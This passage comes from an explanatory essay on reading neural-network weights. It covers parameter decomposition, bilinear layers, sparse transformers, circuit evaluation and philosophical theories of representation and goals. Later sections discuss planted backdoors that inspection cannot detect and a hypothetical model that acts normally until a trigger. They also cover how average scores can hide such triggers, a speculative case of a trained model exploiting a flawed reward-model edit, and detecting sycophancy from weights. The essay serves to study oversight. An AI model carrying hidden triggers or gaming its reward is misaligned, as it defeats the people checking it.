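| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add random noise to the activations | 97.8% | 76.90% |

Every change affected both kinds of network in the same direction. Different results could have counted against the coset account, but these were weak evidence for it. The effects probably reflect something that both kinds of network share, such as units that add a number from each input and respond to whether the two numbers cancel. This would fit with the approximate cosets of McCracken and colleagues, which exist for prime numbers too.

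### Rival algorithms and rival descriptions

Both disputes were about which simpler description of the networks to use, not about what the networks calculate. One person could say that the network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) copies its input, another could say that it separates positive from negative numbers and puts them back together, and both would be right.

A useful test of whether two descriptions are of different algorithms is whether they predict different results for some change to the network. The clock and the pizza do, as the experiments with a single circle showed, so they are different algorithms, though a network can run one for some frequencies and the other for the rest. The representation and coset accounts were compatible as descriptions of individual units, and they conflicted only because each was presented as the whole algorithm. Some researchers still treat these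 two accounts as opposed. McCracken and colleagues (2025), for example, describe the work of Stander and colleagues as refuting the claim that networks generally learn the representation algorithm.

Running the networks settled the first dispute, although the weights could have settled much of it for networks with fixed attention. A closer reading of the weights settled most of the second, and attempts at proof showed where that reading was still incomplete. A good match between a formula and the logits would not have been enough to settle either dispute.

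Even a tight proof doesn't make a description unique. Wu and colleagues' formula adds up penalties for each pair of points, but they also give a second version, which undoes the two inputs from the candidate answer, writes the result as a matrix, and compares that matrix with a fixed one. This second version looks much more like the diagonal sums of Chughtai and colleagues. The two versions are equal for every input, so no test of the outputs and no bound on accuracy could favor one over the other. The version with penalties is more useful for predicting what happens when a unit is missing, because it gives each unit a role.

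## Whether methods for larger networks use the weights alone

Researchers could turn many of the weights in the modular addition and permutation networks into labeled tables, but they can't do this for the MLP layers inside a language model. Several newer methods try to explain such models through their weights, but nearly all of them also use text or images at some step, whether to split the weights into parts, choose which parts to study, name those parts or check the result.

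### One matrix, many ways to split it

Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices, in the hope that each one does one job. The simplest are rank-one matrices, which respond to only one direction in their input and produce output along only one direction.

Consider a layer that copies two numbers unchanged. We can split its matrix into a part that copies the first number and a part that copies the second. We can also split it into a part that writes the average of the two numbers in both places and a part that adds back the differences from that average:

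| Input | Split by position | Split by average and difference |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 0 | (6, 0) + (0, 0) | (3, 3) + (3, −3) |
| 4, 4 | (4, 0) + (0, 4) | (4, 4) + (0, 0) |

Both splits add up to the same weights, so choosing between them requires information about the inputs. If one of the two numbers is usually 0, the first split is simpler because one part is enough for most inputs. If the two numbers are usually equal, the second split is simpler.

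Parameter decomposition uses data to make this choice. The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, made every part as large as the whole network, which took a lot of memory. It estimated each part's importance from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. Researchers had to decide in advance how many parts the network uses on each input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that this earliest version found the right parts in toy networks only within a very narrow range of settings.

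Their own version uses rank-one parts and trains a small helper network for each. The helper receives the part's activation on an input and predicts the part's importance, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). The method then shrinks the less important parts by random amounts and adjusts the parts and helpers until this shrinking hardly changes the network's output. It recovered the known mechanisms in several toy networks.

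The interpretability company Goodfire published a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition, in May 2026. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* sets four requirements:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
- Removing the other parts, fully or partly and in any combination, does not change the output.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

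The third requirement is stricter than it may seem because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would appear unnecessary in a test that only removes them together. But removing only the first lowers the logit by 5, so the network uses both. With thousands of parts, random removals may never produce the most harmful combination, so the new version searches for it.

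Without this requirement, someone could invent a separate part for every input, each made to give the network's output for that input. That decomposition would match the network perfectly on those inputs without explaining how it works.

### A decomposed language model

Goodfire's researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They split 24 matrices into parts, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 parts available, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text.

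A leftover matrix holds whatever the parts miss, so the total always equals the original weights. The researchers tested the parts without this leftover. In the table, a lower loss means better predictions, and the last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it first reached the same loss:

| Version of the model | Loss on new text | Share of training compute |
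|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts kept | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unneeded parts removed completely | 2.94 | 12% |

The results are worse when the researchers search for harmful removals. They measured how much the predictions differed from the original model's using the KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160 steps, so the model needs some combinations of the supposedly unneeded parts. The researchers don't know how much robustness to require, because a strict enough search could also reject a correct decomposition by exploiting small interactions between unused parts. Trying every combination is also impossible. If the model needs 205 of 9,972 parts at some position, there are 2⁹⁷⁶⁷ ways to keep or remove the rest, not counting partial removals.

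One example shows how much the search matters. In "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers looked for the parts behind this prediction twice, once with harmful combinations included in the search and once without:

| Parts kept | Probability of "her" | Probability after the most harmful changes found to the other parts |
|---|---|---|
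| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six parts do not fully explain why the model predicts "her", and even the account with 150 parts is incomplete. Some of the six carry information about femaleness forward from "princess", and the rest raise the probability of a pronoun after "lost". Together they give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, so an ordinary ablation would make them seem sufficient. But the model also contains parts that favor other words, and the six do nothing to suppress them.

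The researchers also found a part of the model that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and edited by hand the direction it writes, so that the model predicted a surprised face instead. This is good evidence that they understood what the part does. However, they had picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

### Where text enters the decomposition

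In Goodfire's *Paper Summary* (2026), the company contrasts its method with sparse autoencoders, which decompose a model's activations on a data set instead of the model itself. This is right about what the method splits, since every part is a piece of the real weights. But text determines much of how it splits them:

| Step | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Making the parts and the leftover add up to the weights | Weights |
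| Predicting which parts the model needs | Activations on text |
| Checking that the other parts are removable | The model's outputs on text |
| Labeling a part | Texts on which the part is important |
| Measuring how strongly a query part and a key part interact | Weights, plus the usual sign of each part's activation on text |

The analysis comes closest to using weights alone in the last row. The researchers multiply the two parts' weights and adjust for the distance between tokens. But each part's activation can be positive or negative, so the product doesn't determine whether the pair raises or lowers attention. The researchers describe taking the sign from data as cheating slightly.

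The parts can add up to all of the model's weights without identifying every mechanism. Suppose none of the text triggers one of the mechanisms, just as inputs below 99.9 don't trigger the third unit in the small ReLU network. The mechanism's weights are still in the total, but they don't matter for any activation the helper network receives, and removing them never changes an output. Nothing in the method therefore favors giving them a part of their own, so they may end up in the leftover or be divided among parts with unrelated labels.

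Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, use this dependence on data deliberately. Their method, presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, searches only for the parts that process inputs chosen by the researcher. One large catch-all part handles everything else. Extracting the parts that process CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, took about 7% of the computation that fully decomposing a four-layer model had taken. In a 12-layer model, they removed and altered memorized sequences with negligible effects on how the model handled other inputs.

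This makes decomposition more practical for larger models, but the catch-all part is unexplained by design. A trigger would stay in the catch-all unless someone already suspected it and included it among the chosen inputs.

### Layers that weights describe exactly

Another approach is to change the network so that its weights are easier to analyze. A bilinear layer computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them, instead of using a ReLU. Each output is therefore a sum of products of pairs of inputs, and we can write the coefficients of those products in a matrix.

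Take a layer that multiplies two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Each of the two orders, x₁x₂ and x₂x₁, gets half the coefficient, so the matrix has 0.5 in the two off-diagonal places and 0 on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5. The first belongs to the direction in which both numbers rise together, and the second to the direction in which one rises as the other falls. This gives

x₁x₂ = 0.5 × ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − 0.5 × ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

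For 3 and 2, the two terms are 6.25 and 0.25, and their difference is 6. The formula is exact for every input, and finding it required only the weights. Parameter decomposition needed data to choose between splits, but here the weights determine the eigenvectors, apart from their signs, as long as no two eigenvalues are equal.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) applied this analysis to trained networks in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained classifiers on small images, including handwritten digits, and calculated the eigenvectors of the matrix for each digit's logit. Each eigenvector has one number per pixel, so people can view it as an image. The main eigenvectors often looked like pen strokes, and keeping only a few per digit preserved most of the accuracy. Pearce and colleagues also used the weights to design patterns that made the classifiers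 give wrong answers. These patterns are especially good evidence because they are predictions from the weights that running the classifier can prove wrong.

Data can still enter this analysis in three places. The first is the choice of output direction. A digit classifier has one labeled output per digit, but a layer inside a language model has no such labels. Pearce and colleagues studied a small language model trained on children's stories, using directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from text. They found a circuit that reverses sentiment in phrases such as "not good". They read the interactions between the circuit's directions from the weights, but they relied on text to choose and name those directions.

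Data can also affect which eigenvectors seem important. In the multiplication example, the two eigenvalues are the same size, but if x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the second term is always 0 and only the first matters. Ranking eigenvectors by eigenvalue size ignores this, and correcting the ranking requires a description of the inputs. Finally, people recognize a pen stroke because they have seen handwriting, which is knowledge from outside the weights.

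An exact formula also doesn't have to match the most natural description of a mechanism. Most people would describe the example as multiplying two numbers, not as subtracting one square from another. Eigenvectors are also always at right angles to each other, even if the directions a network uses are not.

The method covers one layer at a time. If we feed the output of one bilinear layer into another, we get products of up to four inputs, and each further layer doubles that number. Twelve layers could produce products of 4,096 inputs, so the exact formula quickly becomes too large to write out.

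### Explaining weights one at a time

A third approach is to train a network so that almost all its weights are zero and then try to explain the rest. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for individual weights in the MLP layers of two sparse models, in which 98% to 99% of the weights are zero. They compared these with two ordinary, or dense, models.

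They set one weight to zero, ran the model on text or code, and collected the places where its predictions changed most. They then used a language model to generate short computer programs describing those places, such as "the token is one of these numbers". To score a description, they removed the weight only where the description did not apply, and then only where it did.

Suppose that removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. Keeping it only at positions where the description applies reduces the increase to 0.002, so the description recovers 80% of the effect. Keeping it only at the other positions leaves an increase of 0.009, so those positions account for 10%. The score is 80%, the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%). A description passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of all positions.

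The researchers then scored each description on text that had played no part in writing it. For the strictest test, they used ten separate samples of new text and required a high average that was unlikely to be luck:

| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on new text | Pass the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
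| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on the Pile | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights the researchers sampled. The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, but the difference from dense models is large even by the strictest test. The fall from 12.0% to 0.4% for Pythia-70m shows that a description can easily fit the text it came from without explaining the weight.

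Each explanation is about a single weight, but all the evidence for it is behavioral. Researchers ran the model to find where the weight matters, and to choose and test a description of it. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. For example, one weight in the model trained on stories affects predictions near words such as "called" and "shouted", but this doesn't explain how the model uses the weight. Training a sparse model makes these descriptions more reliable, but they still require data.

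### Language models as readers of weights

The approach that comes closest to using weights alone is to give them to a language model as a list of numbers and ask what the network does. Takehi and colleagues tried this in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and reported several successes. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, adding more attempts, grading rules written in advance and some untrained networks as controls. In these tests, Claude could not run the network it was reading:

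| Question about the network | Result |
|---|---|
| Has anyone trained it? | Recognized all 10 untrained networks |
| Which attention heads copy? | Included the right head in 15 of 15 attempts |
| Which language was it trained on? | Right in 5 of 15 attempts |
| Which Atari game does it play? | Right in 14 of 20 attempts |
| Which simple control task does it perform? | Right in 13 of 40 attempts |
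| Which of two models is sycophantic? | Right in 6 of 6 attempts |

The result for copying heads is the strongest evidence that Claude actually read the weights. Claude wrote code to multiply the weight matrices into QK and OV products, much as Elhage and colleagues did, although the prompt didn't suggest it. Every head it identified as a copying head had a higher copying score than every head it left out. Kundu obtained those scores by running the full models on repeated random characters.

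By contrast, Claude answered "English" every time it had to name the training language, so it was right only about the English model. For the control tasks, Kundu had added unused inputs and outputs to make all the networks the same shape. That shape happened to match the game LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. In a second version with a different shape, Claude mentioned the unused inputs in 7 of 28 attempts, and those were the only ones it got right.

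Claude's Atari results depended on both the networks' weights and what it remembered about the games. The networks received the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input, and Claude correctly found the bytes with the largest weights. It recognized Pong and Breakout largely because it remembered which byte stores the position of the ball or the player in those games. It also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but it couldn't match them to anything it remembered and never named the game correctly.

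The last row of the table is the closest to a claim about a model's character. Claude picked the sycophantic model, the one that tells people what they want to hear, six times in a row without seeing either model's output. That would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time, or more often if repeated attempts on the same pair tend to agree. GPT-6 Astra had failed in all four of its attempts at this task. But the task is much easier than discovering an unknown trait in a single model, because the trait was known in advance and Claude had two models to compare.

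*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* more directly distinguishes finding structure in the weights from naming the outputs. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, this time without tools. One network had learned CIFAR-10, a set of photos of animals and vehicles, and Claude named all ten of its outputs correctly. In an earlier test with the same network, the outputs had been in a different order. Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but it named them as if they were in the usual order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong.

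Claude made a similar mistake with a network trained on satellite images. It noticed that a feature associated with dark green favored one output and called that output "frog", but the correct label was "trees". Most of these tests were run only once, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader. Still, the errors follow a pattern in that Claude gets the structure from the weights and the names from data sets it already knows. The reader therefore still relies on data from its training, which is harder to notice than in a method that openly uses text.

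Special training can make a language model better at reading another network's weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trains models to do this and lets them pass some of the calculations to ordinary code. These models reached up to 99% accuracy at simulating small transformers they had not seen in training. But simulating a network on a chosen input is another way of running it, so the result is behavioral evidence.

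## What the unexplained part of a network can hide

Every account of a language model so far leaves part of the model unexplained. Researchers often summarize the size of that part with a single score based on the model's loss. At each position in a text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss is measured in nats, and a loss of 3 nats corresponds to a probability of about 5%.

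### The share of loss recovered

To score an account, researchers measure the average loss of the intact network, of the network with some part replaced by the account's version of it, and of the network with that part ablated. The score is

share recovered = (ablated loss − account's loss) / (ablated loss − network's loss)

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses this formula and ablates by setting activations to zero. Suppose the loss is 3.00 for the network, 10.00 after ablation and 3.07 for the account. The account then recovers 6.93 of the 7.00 that ablation adds to the loss, or 99%.

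The score depends on how much the ablation raises the loss. If researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros and the ablated loss were 5.00, the same account would score 1.93/2.00, or 96.5%. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that scores based on different ablations aren't comparable.

A decomposed model can also score high after losing much of its ability. One version of Goodfire's decomposed model performed as if it had been trained with about a quarter of the original compute. If the ablated loss were 10, that version would still score 98.2%.

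Suppose the account is wrong by 10 nats on one token in a million, for example by giving a word a probability of 0.004% where the network gives it 90%. This error changes the average loss by 10/1,000,000 = 0.00001, which is 7,000 times smaller than the unexplained 0.07. The account would have to recover more than 99.9998% of the loss for the unexplained part to be smaller than this change.

The average also doesn't show how the 0.07 is spread across tokens. An account that is slightly wrong on every token can get the same score as one that is wrong by 10 nats on 7,000 tokens in every million and perfect on the rest.

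This matters for goals because the behavior people worry about most may be rare by nature, as with the model that acts normally until it detects the year 2032. An explanation that leaves out the trigger could score 99% on today's text whether or not the model has the trigger, so the score is very weak evidence that the trigger is absent.

### Circuits that miss a model's mistakes

Averages can hide failures even on ordinary inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits for the task in which GPT-2 small must work out whether John bought flowers for Mary or for himself. The model chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. A circuit that always chose the correct name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time while reproducing none of its mistakes.

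The researchers replaced everything outside each circuit with average activations and checked how often the circuit chose the same name as the model:

| How researchers found the circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Automated search (ACDC) | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Automated search (EAP-IG) | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Automated search (Edge Pruning) | 98.3% | 11.4% |

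The circuit found by hand agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, yet it misses most of the model's errors. Some of this gap may arise because models often make mistakes when two answers have similar logits, where a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the result. But on this task the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared prompts where the model's choice was equally close. One circuit for completing Python documentation showed no such gap, reproducing 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers.

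The researchers could find causes for the missing errors. After they added 63 attention-head outputs to the circuit found by hand, it reproduced 75% of the errors on 26,000 new prompts instead of 14%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. With random additions of the same kind, it reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. In 107 of them, it chose the correct name once the researchers replaced what the added heads had read about the object, such as a bone, with what they read about a snack. So the original circuit left out a mechanism by which the object can affect which name the model chooses.

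uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, had already found a sign of this. They looked for the inputs on which the circuit's predictions differed most from the model's. The average KL divergence was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64, and many of the worst cases involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Their test was harsher than the original one, because the replacement activations could come from sentences about a different object and place. A circuit for a task about years had no comparable failures.

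They also calculated that 31,236 random runs are enough to set a limit on the worst cases that holds, with 99.9% confidence, for all but 0.1% of inputs. But inputs outside that limit could still be as common as one in a thousand, which is a thousand times more common than one in a million.

### How much remains unexplained in language models

Many measurements for language models come from sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations from a few learned directions. A transcoder imitates a whole MLP layer with many units, only a few of which are active on any input. The reconstruction error is the difference between the original and the imitation.

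In 2024, autoencoders for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in one layer's activations. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what such autoencoders leave out. Their results for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B fit the curve

unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708/d^0.317

where d is the number of learned directions. The unexplained share is about 31% with 16,000 directions and 22% with a million. According to the curve it would never fall below 18.6%, although this limit is an extrapolation.

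An autoencoder's error is partly predictable. Engels and colleagues could predict the size of the error on a token from the model's activation, using a linear formula that explained 70% to 95% of the variation. Larger autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Part of the error itself was also linearly predictable. The rest stayed about the same size in larger autoencoders, at least in the middle layers studied, so the researchers suspect that it isn't made of directions a larger autoencoder would eventually learn. Both parts of the error worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

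Autoencoders trained on a single subject leave less unexplained. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on clinical text had a smaller error than general ones, but a larger share of that error was unpredictable.

An autoencoder can explain much of the variance in its data and still miss rare features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a test on artificial data, where researchers knew all the true directions. Autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and almost all of those were among the most common.

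A small share of the variance can also have a large effect on behavior. In a 2026 experiment that the survey describes, Gurnee and colleagues isolated a component of a concept's activations that accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance. When they swapped this component for another concept's, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The survey found no independent replication.

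Errors can build up when researchers replace activations throughout a model with reconstructions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports a test of this using cross-layer transcoders, whose units can write to several layers. The model's top prediction stayed the same on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile.

Researchers often add a correction at every layer so that the altered model matches the original exactly on the prompt they are studying. The corrections contain whatever the transcoders got wrong, so this match isn't evidence for the explanation. In an 18-layer model studied in 2025, 39% of the influence researchers traced through the network passed through such corrections. Researchers who applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

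Results from 2026 vary with the model and the test. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026), transcoders for a 0.6-billion-parameter model preserved its top prediction 98.7% of the time, but the test used small sets of prompts chosen to study memory in AI agents. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested how well transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters imitate a layer's response to small changes in its input. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a sparse selection of the layer's own neurons, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

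### Planted behavior that inspection cannot find

There is a theoretical limit on what anyone can find by inspecting some networks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to approve loans. The company could plant a backdoor, hidden behavior that only someone with a secret key can reliably trigger. Checking the network's accuracy on sample applications would probably not reveal it.

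Reading the weights may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain simple kinds of network, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a network with a backdoor from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data. An algorithm is efficient if the computation it needs doesn't grow too quickly with the size of the network. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. The weights still determine the hidden behavior, so someone with unlimited computing power could find it.

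However, the theorem shows only that unreadable networks can exist, not that ordinary training produces them. It assumes that someone chooses a secret and interferes with training to hide it. Ordinary training changes weights to reduce the loss, and nothing in that procedure rewards making the weights hard to read.

This reply works only if people trust everyone who took part in the training, so it does little to reassure someone who gets the weights from a stranger. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such a customer could require proof that the training was done honestly, but producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself.

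Ordinary networks can also be hard to read. As far as anyone knows, nobody hid anything in the language models above, yet their reconstruction errors are still large. Training can also lead a network to behave in ways that an incomplete explanation misses, without anyone intending it. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give an example that they acknowledge is speculative. If researchers use an incomplete circuit to edit a reward model, a network that scores another model's outputs during training, the model being trained may end up producing the kinds of output on which the edit fails.

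### Worst case, randomness and search

Researchers have three main ways to deal with the part of a network they can't explain. They can assume that it does as much harm as possible, assume that it behaves randomly, or search for cases where it does harm.

Suppose an account gives the correct answer a lead of 5 over the nearest wrong answer. It leaves out 10,000 small effects, each of which raises or lowers that lead by 0.01 depending on the input.

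In the worst case, all the effects lower the lead at once, for a total of −100. The lead falls from 5 to −95, so the account doesn't guarantee a right answer. If each effect is equally likely to raise or lower the lead, independently of the others, their total is typically about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. A wrong answer then requires a total five times that size in the harmful direction, which happens on about 1 in 3.5 million inputs. Someone could also search for inputs that make the lead as small as possible. If the lowest lead they find is 2, they know only that this search didn't find a failure.

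Now suppose that 1,000 of the effects all lower the lead whenever a certain phrase appears, which happens in 1 in 10,000 inputs. They lower it by 10, so the network almost always gets these inputs wrong:

| Treatment | Conclusion | Effect of the phrase on that conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst | The lead could be as low as −95 | Still true, and still no guarantee |
| Assume randomness | Wrong on 1 in 3.5 million inputs | Too low by a factor of about 350 |
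| Search | The lowest lead found is 2 | Changes only if the search finds the phrase |

Assuming the worst is the only one of these approaches that can rule out a rare failure, but it rarely gives a useful limit. Compact proofs do this through pessimal ablation. Yip and colleagues proved limits this way for a single small layer, and even those were far above the actual error. They warn that whatever an account leaves unconstrained in an MLP layer makes it harder to detect anomalies and give strong guarantees.

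Assuming that the unexplained part of a network is random gives much more useful numbers if the assumption is right. Wu and colleagues accurately estimated the probability of rare outputs in networks with random weights. But a trigger is nonrandom structure, so it violates the assumption. Reconstruction errors are also partly predictable, which is a reason to doubt that the unexplained part of a language model is random.

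Finding a failure, such as the harmful removals reported in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, is strong evidence that an account of a network is incomplete. When a search finds no failures, the result is only as convincing as the method's record of finding known ones. No efficient search would reliably find the backdoor in the networks covered by Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem.

A search usually requires running the network, but the other two approaches can work from the weights if the unexplained part is itself a set of weights. Parameter decomposition leaves over matrices of weights, so researchers can calculate how large an effect those matrices could have. A transcoder has a different mathematical form from the layer it approximates, and researchers usually measure its error by running both on text. The error may differ on other kinds of text.

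We can also combine searching with assuming randomness. If a search finds the phrase in the example, we no longer have to treat the 1,000 effects as independent, and we can correct the estimated failure rate from 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 10,000.

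## Whether weights alone can say what a network represents or wants

Even a complete explanation of a network's weights might not show what the network's numbers stand for. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes a representation as something inside a system that stands for something else, often outside the system. Philosophers call what a representation stands for its content. The three-unit ReLU network's weights didn't determine whether its input was a temperature or a price, and weights can even leave open which operation a network performs.

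### One network that adds and multiplies

Suppose a network receives two tokens from a vocabulary of six and outputs a third. We call the tokens 0 to 5 and prove from the weights that the network always adds them modulo 6. For example, 2 and 4 give 0.

Now rename the tokens. The token we called n becomes 3ⁿ modulo 7:

| Old name | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

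Multiplying powers of 3 adds their exponents, so under the new names the network multiplies modulo 7. The tokens 2 and 4 keep their names, but their output is now called 1 instead of 0, which is correct because 2 × 4 = 8, or 1 modulo 7. The old sum 3 + 5 = 2 becomes 6 × 5 = 30, or 2 modulo 7.

The weights are identical under both sets of names, so they can't show whether the network adds or multiplies. Running the network doesn't help either, because both descriptions predict the same output token for any given pair.

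Even if we know that a network adds, we may not know which number each token represents. In the network that adds modulo 113, we could double the number assigned to each token, so that 8 + 6 = 14 becomes 16 + 12 = 28. The network would still add correctly, but its wave of frequency 14 would now have frequency 7. Multiplying the assigned numbers by any other whole number from 1 to 112 also works.

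### Rocks and logic gates

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam made the much more sweeping claim that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the argument with a machine that alternates between states A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can use A for its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes after noon, and B for its states during the minutes between. The rock then goes through A B A B A B A, as the machine requires.

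Chalmers replied that an object implements a machine only if it would also have made the right transitions in other circumstances. The names were fitted to seven minutes of the rock's history and don't determine what else it would have done. He found this requirement too weak on its own, because a rock with a clock and a dial could meet it for any machine that takes no input. He therefore also required the machine's state to have many parts that can vary independently, each matching a separate part of the object. Very few objects meet this second requirement for a complex machine.

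Weights determine what a network would do on inputs nobody has tried, so Putnam's argument is no reason to doubt the algorithms that researchers have read from weights. But both descriptions of the six-token network are right for every possible input, so Chalmers's reply gives no reason to prefer one. The philosopher Oron Shagrir makes a related objection to Chalmers, that one system can implement several machines at once.

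Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, describe an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if high means true, but "or" if low means true, because one low input is enough to make the output low. Larger circuits have the same problem, since only 1 in 65,536 of the true-or-false functions with five inputs stays the same when we swap true and false throughout.

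In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir separate this problem from uncertainty about how to group physical states. If a gate has low, middle and high voltages, whether it computes "and" or "or" can depend on whether we count the middle range as low or high. Describing a network's unit as simply on or off requires a similar choice. The next layer's weights can help with that choice because they show which differences in activation affect the rest of the network.

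We could try to avoid the problem by describing only what the rival descriptions share. Addition modulo 6 and multiplication modulo 7 have the same group structure, so we could just name that structure. Fresco and colleagues object to a similar approach to the gate. They argue that saying it computes either "and" or "or" lets us predict its behavior but tells us less than either answer would, and may end the investigation too early.

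### Theories of content

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) writes that many theories of content rely on information, use or both. On an information-based theory, such as Fred Dretske's, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. On a use-based theory, a state represents what it helps the system deal with or bring about.

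*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects information theories with probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict some fact from a network's activations. But a successful probe is weak evidence that the network uses the fact. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that, under a mild assumption, a language model's internal version of a sentence contains exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. For this reason, one of Harding's criteria, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, requires the system to use the information in its task.

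Chalmers describes an experiment that tested both whether a network carries certain information and whether it uses it. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes that could tell from its activations whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the pattern for a black piece into the pattern for a white one, the network chose moves that suited a white piece. This is good evidence that the pattern represents the piece, but the researchers got all of it by running the network.

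Teleological theories, such as Ruth Millikan's, hold that a state's content also depends on what the state did while evolution or learning was shaping the system. Nicholas Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines several of these ideas. As the philosopher Frances Egan summarizes it, to have content, a state must correlate with relevant features of the surroundings or match their structure, and the system must process it by an algorithm that is crucial to performing some function. The function depends on the system's history.

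Egan holds that explaining a computation requires only mathematical content, for example that some part adds two quantities. On this view, what the quantities stand for is a gloss that people add for their own purposes. Shea reports Egan's objection that the contents in Shea's own theory explain nothing. But for the six-token network, even the mathematical content depends on how we name the tokens.

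### Two conditions for a goal

A claim such as "this vector is the network's objective" is true only if the vector tracks an outcome and the network's choice of action depends on the vector. Neither condition is enough alone. A system could track the risk of a war without wanting one, and Chalmers stresses that believing a dangerous outcome has occurred is very different from having it as a goal. A network could also raise the score of whichever option is listed first, which would affect its choices without tracking any outcome.

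Suppose a network receives two numbers about each option, calculates

score = 3 × first number − second number

and picks the option with the highest score:

| Option | First number | Second number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 8 |

We can prove from the weights that this one quantity ranks the options, whatever the numbers are, and that adding 1 to the first number always has the same effect on the ranking as adding 3 to the second. No finite list of choices could prove this by itself.

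The weights alone don't show what the numbers a network processes measure. The same two numbers could be dollars saved and days until delivery in a shopping assistant, or the user's predicted approval and the length of the reply in a chatbot. The same weights would then steer the shopping assistant toward savings and the chatbot toward approval.

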